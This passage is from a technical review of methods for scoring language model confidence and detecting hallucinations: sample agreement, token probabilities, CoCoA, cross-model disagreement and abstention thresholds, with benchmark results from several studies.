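The descriptions gave weaker results. The best correlation for each model ranged from 0.37 to 0.62. With GPT-4o mini, the best-performing confidence score was the lack of contradiction between whole responses, so splitting an answer into claims is not always worth the extra computation.

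These correlations compare answers to different prompts, so they don't show whether average claim support can pick the best of ten biographies of the same person.

Oh and Lee's method selects among long responses to one prompt, but it compares whole responses. Across five benchmarks with long answers, the method did better on average than earlier consistency methods and added at most 0.9% to the running time.

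### Choosing one sentence at a time

Software can also select sentences while the model is writing. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, call their version Sample & Select. The model samples five possible first sentences, and the software keeps the one with the highest score:

score = (1/number of tokens) · Σ (number of the five sentences that contain the token)

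A token found in all five sentences adds 5 to the sum, and a token found only in its own sentence adds 1. The model then samples five candidates for the second sentence, each continuing from the chosen first one, and the process repeats for later sentences. The score uses no entailment model and takes little compute, but common words such as "the" also count as agreement, so a bland sentence can score high.

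Malon and Zhu tested the method on summaries of 175 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. For comparison, they also ranked whole summaries by mean log-probability and by entailment agreement, as Wan and colleagues had done with dialogue. This is a second direct test of the two scores within one prompt. SummaC measures whether the article entails the summary, and QAFactEval compares answers to questions about the two texts. With Llama 2 13B, the results were:

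| Method | CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC | CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval | XSum, SummaC | XSum, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.448 | 0.599 | 0.378 | 0.572 |
| Beam search | 0.474 | 0.637 | 0.386 | **0.616** |
| Ranked by likelihood | 0.464 | 0.628 | 0.380 | 0.607 |
| Ranked by agreement | 0.453 | 0.590 | 0.358 | 0.576 |
| Sample & Select | **0.619** | **0.642** | **0.522** | 0.600 |

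Ranking by likelihood beat ranking by agreement in every column, and in 11 of 12 comparisons across both models, both collections and all three measures of factuality (counting SummaC's two versions separately). This supports the result from the dialogue experiment, at least when the user supplies a text. But neither ranking improved much on ordinary sampling, and ranking by agreement sometimes made the summaries worse.

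The advantage of Sample & Select depends on how factuality is measured. It was far ahead on SummaC with both models, but it had the best QAFactEval score in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. Ranking by likelihood did better in the other three. Human raters judged 74.7% of its CNN/Daily Mail sentences free of errors, against 69.0% for beam search. On XSum the figures were nearly the same, at 74.1% and 73.9%. The raters did not assess the summaries picked by likelihood or agreement.

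Much of the gain on SummaC comes from letting the model continue from the chosen sentence. When Malon and Zhu sampled five complete summaries and then selected sentences from them, the CNN/Daily Mail score fell from 0.619 to 0.510.

### Probabilities of the words that carry a claim

Likelihood can also score individual claims. The simplest method averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens that express a claim. This keeps the rest of the answer from diluting the score, but the score still includes uncertainty about phrasing.

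Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, try to remove that uncertainty. A model may hesitate over which topic to mention next, over which synonym to use, or over the fact itself. Only hesitation over the fact suggests an error. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, isolates it by replacing each word with the model's ten most probable alternatives and running an entailment model on the results:

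CCP(word) = probability of alternatives with the same meaning / probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning

The generated word itself counts among the alternatives with the same meaning. Alternatives that the entailment model labels neutral drop out, because they would have led to a different kind of claim. Suppose the model gives these probabilities at two points in a biography:

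| Text so far | Generated word | Same meaning | Contradictory | Neutral | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She trained as a" | "doctor" (30%) | "physician" (20%) | "lawyer" (10%) | "young" (40%) | 0.83 |
| "She studied in" | "Lund" (30%) | – | "Stockholm" (30%), "Uppsala" (20%) | "the" (20%) | 0.38 |

The two generated words have the same probability, so likelihood doesn't distinguish them. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is much lower for "Lund" because the model also gave substantial probability to other cities. The confidence in a whole claim is the product of its words' CCPs, with function words such as "in" counted as 1.

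In tests on English biographies written by four models, CCP separated supported from unsupported claims with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for perplexity. On 100 claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78 and perplexity 0.65. CCP needs only one answer. The entailment model added 8% to the running time, and a smaller version of it added 3%.

#### Kernel Token Contradiction

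*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. It treats heavy overlap between two tokens' neighbouring words as a sign that the tokens contradict each other. Two prices such as "699" and "499" can fill the same place in a sentence, so they tend to have the same neighbours, whereas "an" and "the" have different ones. The method's score is high only when the language model spreads its probability over several tokens that contradict each other.

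Synonyms might also share neighbours, which would make the method mistake them for contradictions. Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that the method mostly distinguished synonyms from merely related words.

The evaluation covered 16 models in four languages, using 9,359 claims from answers that people had annotated. CCP was slightly better overall, but the new method was more reliable for the claims it flagged first. Up to the point where a fifth of the false claims had been found, the new method's average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. It added 5.6% to the time needed to generate the answers and ran on an ordinary processor. CCP settings with similar overall accuracy added 46% even with a graphics processor, far more than in the original tests. Plain likelihood took less computation than either method but was less accurate.

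### Support and probability on the same claims

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, compared both kinds of score on the same claims. The models wrote biographies and texts on topics from LongFact, a set of prompts about art, science and other subjects. There were 50 topics in each set and five samples per topic. Averaging the AUROCs for the five open models, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters, gives:

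| Score | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the samples | **0.853** | **0.726** |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.552 |

Support outperformed the other scores by a wide margin with every model, on both the biographies and the LongFact topics. Claim-conditioned probability improved on perplexity for the biographies but not for the LongFact topics, where all the token-based scores were close to guessing. These results are the clearest evidence for agreement on long answers, although they again pool claims from many prompts.

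A likely reason is that token probabilities depend on the text the model has already written. If a biography begins by giving someone the wrong profession, the model may assign high probability to an invented career that fits it. A new sample starts without that mistake, so it can contradict both the profession and the career unless the model makes the same mistake again.

### True details that selection removes

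Support depends on both how often the model mentions a fact and how sure it is. In the Lindqvist example, the true claim about orchids and the false one about Lund both have support of 0.2. Most samples contradict the claim about Lund but don't mention orchids at all.

Ranking by average support therefore favours answers that include only the most familiar facts. A biography with only the chemist, Uppsala and varnish claims would average 0.87 and rank above the longer one, at 0.60. The shorter biography is also more accurate here, but it would still rank higher if the longer one had no errors. If the longer one correctly gave Stockholm, with a support of 0.8, it would average only 0.72. Vague claims have a similar advantage, because more samples entail them.

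Bouchard and colleagues found that penalising only contradictions, which might protect rare details, made detection worse. On biographies, the AUROC for claims was 0.63 to 0.73 when they measured the lack of contradiction and 0.72 to 0.79 when they measured entailment. SelfCheckGPT's formula, which ignores the neutral label, also did worse than plain entailment with every model on both sets. Omissions seem to be informative, perhaps because models tend to repeat the facts they know well, but penalising them means losing some true details.

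In the same study, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90% when the software dropped the less supported half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. Out of every 100 claims, the software kept 50, of which about 45 were true. It therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false claims, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

Filtering with other confidence scores also discards many claims. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a filter for claims by GPT-5.4-nano that uses the probability the model assigns to each claim being true. To stay below a 30% error limit, the filter kept only 31.8% of the claims.

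Accuracy alone can hide this loss. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives an answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", a perfect factuality score of 1, so it also counts the claims in each answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims alongside the share that are correct, and uses a language model to judge whether the answers are still helpful.

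Jiang and colleagues reduce the loss by pooling claims from several samples before filtering them, so the final answer can include a fact that the greedy answer left out. In tests on GPT-3.5's biographies of 180 people, the filtered answers were up to 18% more factual than greedy answers with the same number of claims. Filtering only the greedy answer's claims gave a higher peak accuracy, but pooling worked better for more detailed answers. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) also merges consistent parts of several samples, but it uses whole sentences because splitting every sample into smaller claims would require too many resources.

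Jiang and colleagues also replace plain support with closeness centrality. They link each claim to every response that entails it, then score the claim by how few links separate it from everything else in the network. If the two samples that mention orchids otherwise contain well-supported claims, while the two that mention Lund contain many unusual ones, the orchid claim scores higher. At 95% accuracy, filtering by closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best rival filter. Its advantage was much smaller in later tests. Bouchard and colleagues found plain support within 0.01 AUROC of the best score in every test, and Fan and colleagues found closeness slightly better on biographies and slightly worse on LongFact topics.

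These studies all measured the effect of filtering claims, and none reports how much detail is lost when average support is used to choose one complete response from several. The loss should be smaller in that case, because the chosen response keeps all its claims, including the rare ones.

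## Errors the model repeats, and scores that use both signals

Suppose all five candidates for Elvis Presley's birthplace had read "He was born in Memphis." Each would have an agreement score close to 4, nearly three times that of the best answer in the original batch, even though all five are false. Their mean log-probabilities would be identical, so neither score could rank one above another. Even the oracle would fail, because there would be no correct answer to select.

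Drawing more samples helps only slowly. If the model gives the correct answer, Tupelo, in 2% of its samples, a batch of ten will not contain it 82% of the time, and a batch of fifty will not contain it 36% of the time. When the correct answer appears, it is usually alone among many that contradict it, so it gets the lowest agreement score.

Researchers who want to combine the two scores accept that some errors escape both, but they argue that many escape only one. Suppose a model gives a wrong year a probability of 90% and the right year 10%. There is a 35% chance that all ten samples give the wrong year. The samples would then agree perfectly, but the token's 90% probability would still indicate some uncertainty. Conversely, when a model reasons before answering, its final tokens may have probabilities near 100% even if its answer changes from run to run.

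### How often all the samples agree on an error

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree. They tested four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B) on seven datasets, including trivia, finance questions, summaries and photographs of handwritten cheques. They normally drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with similar embeddings.

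Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group of equivalent answers ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, just as it is when all samples give the same correct answer.

These figures probably overstate how often a model repeats the same error, because embeddings can miss small but important differences. Two summaries counted as having the same meaning if their similarity was at least 0.90. Hoche and colleagues, using a different encoder, found an average similarity of 0.91 between answers that differed on the key fact. Two summaries with different revenue figures could therefore easily be grouped together, even though an entailment model might label them contradictory.

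Pawar and colleagues then checked whether token probabilities could help when all the samples fell into one group. Their score, TopK, has two parts:

TopK = average token entropy across the samples + variance of the samples' mean log-probabilities

The first part is high when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities, and the second is high when the model is much more confident in some samples than in others. In the one-group cases, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of the seven datasets. The exception was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set.

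The TopK scores of hallucinations and sound answers still overlapped heavily. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations in these cases scored lower than the median sound answer. A threshold at that median would miss those hallucinations while flagging half of the sound answers. An uninformative score would miss 50% of the hallucinations, so token uncertainty ranged from fairly useful to slightly misleading.

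Token probabilities might catch errors like one in a finance question, where the correct answer was 15 December 2022 and the hallucinated answer changed only the year, to 2021. This change barely alters the sentence's embedding, but the model may have given the wrong year a low probability.

Samples can also disagree when all of them are right. AmbigQA includes a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

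Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, but it doesn't reliably expose errors. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. The AUROC of a classifier that used both signals rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, the same temperature increase lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46.

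### Multiplying the two signals

CoCoA, the method that Vashurin and colleagues propose, multiplies an answer's own uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the other samples:

CoCoA(y) = u(y) · (1/M) · Σ [1 − similarity(y, sample j)], summed over the M samples

Here u(y) is the answer's negative log-probability, either summed or averaged over its tokens. A low score means high confidence, so the best choice is the answer with the lowest score.

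The formula is another case of minimum Bayes risk. The loss from giving answer y when the ideal answer is r is u(y) · (1 − similarity(y, r)). Since u(y) does not depend on r, it factors out of the average over r. This shows which loss CoCoA minimises, but not that this loss is the right one.

Two of the invented Presley candidates illustrate the calculation, using the entailment probabilities averaged over both directions as the similarity:

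| Candidate | Uncertainty (mean) | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tupelo, Mississippi (true) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Memphis, Tennessee (false) | 0.30 | 0.80 | **0.24** |

CoCoA selects the false candidate. The true candidate has 40% more uncertainty but only about 18% less dissimilarity, so likelihood outweighs agreement. A better measure of similarity could reverse the result. If every pair among the three true answers scored 0.95, as the two Memphis answers did, and all other pairs scored 0.02, CoCoA would select the true candidate, whose score would be slightly lower (0.216 against 0.224).

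Multiplication also has a drawback when the model repeats an error, which is when the token signal is most needed. If all the samples are identical to the answer, its average dissimilarity is zero, and so is its CoCoA score, however improbable its tokens were. In practice, differences in wording usually keep the score above zero, but near-perfect agreement still suppresses most of the token signal.

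#### Results against each part alone

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, all without instruction tuning. They scored each greedy answer against a set of random samples, and measured similarity with a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The measure is the one that Agnimo and colleagues use, in which 1 matches an ideal ordering, but it covers discarding only up to half of the answers. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

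| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Average similarity to the samples | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CoCoA with the sum | **0.49** | **0.51** | **0.32** |
| CoCoA with the mean | **0.49** | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Combining likelihood and similarity worked better than using either alone in all three tasks. The gain was large for translation, but for question answering it was only about 0.02 over similarity alone. On TriviaQA with Llama, similarity alone did slightly better than either version of CoCoA. For summaries, similarity alone was close to useless, but multiplying likelihood by it still improved on likelihood alone.

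Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two parts and concluded that multiplying works better. In their detailed results, this depends on which log-probability the formula uses. With the summed log-probability, multiplying averaged 0.47 over the seven datasets and three models, and adding averaged 0.42. With the mean log-probability, both averaged 0.46. Adding probably does worse with the sum because the sum can run into the tens for a long answer, while dissimilarity can't exceed 1 and so has little influence on the total. With the mean, adding performs almost as well as multiplying on average, and it keeps the token signal when all the samples agree.

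These experiments test detection across questions, so they don't show whether CoCoA picks better answers than either score alone. The closest evidence is Nguyen and colleagues' test of likelihood-weighted consensus, which clearly helped only one of five models. Vashurin and colleagues report how well likelihood alone picks a sample. With Llama on TriviaQA, a random sample had an average quality of 0.63, the sample with the highest mean log-probability 0.69, and the greedy answer also 0.69. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracies were 23%, 43% and 55%, in the same order. Choosing by likelihood was therefore better than choosing at random, but no better than greedy decoding.

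### Tests on newer models and other benchmarks

Pawar and colleagues included CoCoA in their comparison. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4 on three of the datasets and the average over all seven. Von Neumann entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses graded similarities between samples instead of sorting them into groups.

| Score | Finance and law questions | AmbigQA | Financial summaries | Average of seven |
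|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.54 | 0.63 | **0.75** | 0.65 |
| TopK | **0.72** | 0.63 | 0.56 | **0.69** |
| CoCoA with the sum | 0.58 | **0.67** | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CoCoA with the mean | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A different score performed best on each of the three datasets. CoCoA with the sum was never far below the better of the two semantic scores, and on average it nearly matched TopK. These results are a reasonable argument for combining signals when nobody knows in advance which one will work.

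The financial summaries also show that grouping was part of the problem. Standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing, but von Neumann entropy reached 0.75 using the same embeddings, so the samples must have differed in ways related to hallucination that the grouping hid. This was not true of every model, since von Neumann entropy scored only 0.47 on these summaries with GPT-4.1-mini.

TopK's results with GPT-5.4 provide little evidence about mean log-probability as a confidence score. The service returned the probability of only one token at each step, which made the entropy part of TopK zero. This left only the variance of the mean log-probability between samples, which measures how steady the model's confidence is, so TopK would rate an answer as certain even if its mean log-probability were consistently low.

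The differences between scores are also uncertain because the datasets are small. Six have between 154 and 200 usable questions, and the seventh has 30. For GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.66 to 0.81 for TopK, 0.60 to 0.77 for CoCoA with the sum, and 0.42 to 0.59 for standard semantic entropy. The first two intervals overlap heavily, but both lie above the third. On every dataset, the leading method's interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

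#### Learning how to combine them

The combination can be learned from labelled examples instead of set by a fixed formula. Pawar and colleagues tried two methods. The first uses semantic entropy when the samples form several groups, and a classifier based on token probabilities when they form only one. The second, called Stacked, feeds both kinds of signal into a single classifier for every question.

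Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked had or shared the highest AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and the switching method in three. Purely semantic scores led in only one. Stacked was within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 of the 26. But it had three variants, which gave it more chances to lead, and it had to be trained on labelled hallucinations from the same dataset. With GPT-5.4, methods that needed no such training led or shared the lead on six of the seven datasets.

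#### Forty-six scores on hallucination benchmarks

Agnimo and colleagues tested more broadly whether combining signals helps. They compared 46 scores on RAGTruth, PreciseWikiQA, a set of long answers and a set of questions about things that don't exist. They used three older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to answers from particular models.

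Claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA with the sum best combined a high average AUROC with a stable rank across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The summed log-probability had a comparable or higher average but was less consistent. No score was reliable in every combination, and on RAGTruth most were close to guessing.

These three scores' rankings of the answers had pairwise correlations of at least 0.78. Including agreement therefore changed the ranking only moderately, which limits how much it could add. In CoCoA with the sum, a likely cause is that the summed log-probability varies much more between answers than the dissimilarity does.

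Which score worked best depended mainly on the dataset. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the scores for each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13 across datasets for the same model, and was 0.30 to 0.71 across models for the same dataset. A score that does well on short factual questions may therefore do poorly on summaries, even with the same model.

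In one case, RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the confidence scores. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Anyone who tests a combined score should check that it does better than counting tokens.

### Comparing answers from different models

Other models may not repeat the error that one model makes in every sample. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this idea to catch confident mistakes. They define three quantities:

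own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − own disagreement

Suppose a model names the same wrong chemist in every sample, so the disagreement among its own answers is 0. If the average similarity between its answers and those of several other models is 0.1, the total uncertainty is 0.9, all of it epistemic. If the other models also named that chemist, the total and epistemic uncertainty would both be close to 0. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as the sum of the model's own disagreement and its epistemic uncertainty, but the first part cancels out when the two are added. The total therefore measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of the other models.

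They tested this on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the amount of sampling equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own disagreement on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on questions asked in a conversation and 0.13 on translation. With Mistral 7B, total uncertainty averaged 0.72 over the tasks, and the best rival score averaged 0.64.

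Even among the 5% of answers on which the model disagreed with itself least, incorrect answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than correct ones. Some earlier methods would miss these errors because they consult a second model only when the first model's samples disagree.

Using total uncertainty instead of a model's own disagreement also improved results for larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to guessing.

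The method can miss errors that models share, because models trained on similar text can learn the same falsehood. It can also indicate uncertainty where there is no error, because models can give different answers that are all correct, especially when summarising. It worked best when a question had one correct answer that the models would express in similar words. The improvement was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but misconceptions that the models share could also have contributed.

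Even when the comparison detects an error, it can't make the original model's false answers true. A system could return another model's answer instead, but it would no longer be choosing among the original model's answers.

### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, that most uncertainty scores for language models, including semantic entropy and graph-based scores such as eccentricity, are a form of clustering. Clustering can show that answers are similar, but not that they are true.

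They apply the same argument to P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, because it relies on the model's existing beliefs. They do not class token probabilities as clustering, but they consider them poor guides to free-form answers. Their broader objection applies to any score that uses no outside evidence, including the mean log-probability.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence that these scores do not measure the same thing. They applied semantic entropy, a graph-based score and P(True) to Qwen2.5-32B and listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Judging by the overlap they report, any two lists shared only about 15% to 37% of their questions, while two random lists would share about 10%.

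Chen and colleagues argue that a person relying on a model's output needs a confidence score that separates true answers from false ones. Researchers already judge scores by that standard whenever they calculate an AUROC against correct answers. One objection is that a score should measure what the model believes, so high confidence in a firmly learned falsehood is accurate and the fault lies with the training. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for studying models, but they don't think it meets the needs of someone relying on the output.

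A second objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption formally and reports broad support for it on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. Consistency is informative where a model's errors vary from one answer to the next.

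Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose it gives the correct answer every time to 70% of questions, a different wrong answer each time to 20%, and the same wrong answer every time to 10%. Agreement perfectly separates correct answers from the varied errors but can't separate them from the repeated errors. Its AUROC would be 0.83, better than most of the scores in this field. Answering only when the samples agree would raise accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. But the samples would agree completely on every remaining error, and drawing more of them would not expose these errors.

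Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a good average can hide the most dangerous errors. They propose measuring how many errors a score catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This test would be much stricter, but doing it properly requires thousands of correct answers. With 200 questions, a single false alarm exceeds the limit. Pawar and colleagues used limits of 1% to 15%, and even at these limits the results are imprecise with so few questions.

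### Declining to answer

If no candidate is correct, the best choice is to return none of them. A system that can abstain has to decide whether to answer as well as which candidate to use, but HalluCounter always returns one of its responses.

How confident the system should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering is worthwhile if the probability p of being correct satisfies:

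p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when its answer's probability of being correct is above 75%. Neither the mean log-probability nor the agreement score gives this probability directly (90% agreement between samples does not mean a 90% chance of being correct), so a developer has to set the cut-off using questions with known answers. Pawar and colleagues give the same advice for TopK and CoCoA.

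Hamidieh and colleagues measured accuracy when models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. Ranking questions by total uncertainty instead of the model's own disagreement raised accuracy modestly on HotpotQA, from 66.2% to 69.2%, and on TriviaQA, from 69.0% to 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Conformal prediction, a more formal approach, returns a set of answers instead of one. The developer uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off at which the set includes a correct answer in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing confidence scores by the size of the sets they require. If a score gives false answers high confidence, the set must include more candidates to reach the correct one.

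This does not remove the limit that sampling imposes. If the samples for 30% of questions include no correct answer, at most 70% of the sets built from samples can contain one, whatever the cut-off. When the samples include no correct answer, the system has to abstain or look beyond them.

Outside evidence can expose errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against a suitable source, such as a search engine, a database or, for a mathematical claim, a program that verifies proofs. This takes more work than computing either score and depends on finding a reliable source, but it could reveal that Presley was born in Tupelo even if every sample gave Memphis. Checking only the answers that a confidence score flags would reduce the work but miss repeated errors, so a system that needs to catch them must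 also check some of the answers on which all the samples agree.
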